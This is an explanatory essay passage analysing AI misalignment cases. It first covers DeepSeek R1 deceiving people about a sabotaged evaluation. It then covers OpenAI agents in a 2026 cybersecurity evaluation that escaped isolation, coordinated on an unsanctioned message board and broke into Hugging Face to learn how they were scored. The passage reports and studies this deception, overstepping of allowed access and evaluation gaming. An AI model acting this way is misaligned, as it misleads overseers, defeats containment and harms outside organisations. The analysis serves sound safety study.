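DeepSeek R1 deceived people about a sabotaged evaluation. Aditya and Gerson, who had written earlier behaviour into its record, attribute the deception to a wish to stay consistent with that behaviour. In its reasoning, R1 had argued that it and the earlier model were the same. A commenter on *Why did my model do that* asks whether R1 actually valued continuity, or whether this argument was only a rule of thumb that happened to settle its uncertainty. Removing sentences about its identity from its reasoning reduced the deception from 46.9% to 33%. Consistency seems to have played a part, but most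 of the deception remained, and a simple account of what R1 wanted does not explain it.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scoring them, rather than stealing the answers.

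Lack of ability can't explain the attack, since breaking into another organisation's systems takes considerable skill. The agents might still have lacked knowledge that would have stopped them, such as the fact that Hugging Face was a real target and not part of the exercise. This kind of confusion is more plausible in an evaluation that asks agents to attack computer systems than in an accounting task.

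The attack looks like misalignment by Leike's definition, because the agents could presumably have attempted their tasks without it. About 500 of the agents on the message board did not join, which suggests that staying out was possible. Carlsmith's definition also fits if the agents had come to value a high score more than the work the score was meant to measure, but METR's finding about their motive leaves some doubt. A student who breaks into an office to read the marking scheme may be planning to cheat or may only want to know what the examiner expects, but in both cases the student has gone far beyond what the examiner allowed.

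Applying the definitions of Christiano and of Shah and colleagues requires more evidence about what the agents believed. If the agents thought OpenAI wanted them to learn about the scoring by any available means, they were trying to help but had badly misunderstood the task. If they knew OpenAI would object and went ahead, they were misaligned by both definitions. Different agents may also have had different reasons. Because the agents communicated, their 700 decisions were not independent, and a few agents may have persuaded many others.

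Poor containment and the agents' motive both contributed to the attack. Agents that should have been isolated were able to reach one another and an outside company, which is a failure of the safeguards whatever the agents wanted. Poor containment alone does not explain the attack, because a pocket calculator in the same badly secured system would not have attacked anything. Better isolation might have prevented harm outside OpenAI, but it would not have changed what the agents were trying to do, so the two faults need separate remedies.

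According to the *Los Angeles Times*, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A court could accept that claim without deciding whether the agents were misaligned.

Experiments could help investigators work out why the agents attempted the break-ins. Investigators could recreate the evaluation in a simulation with no connection to real services, and tell half of the agents in advance exactly how it would score them. If the agents mainly wanted that information, those who already had it should attempt far fewer break-ins. Investigators could then tell the agents explicitly that outside systems were off limits. If the attempts stopped, the original agents had probably misjudged what OpenAI allowed, although the agents in the simulation might have stopped because they recognised the warning as part of a test. If the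 attempts continued, misunderstanding would be a much weaker explanation.
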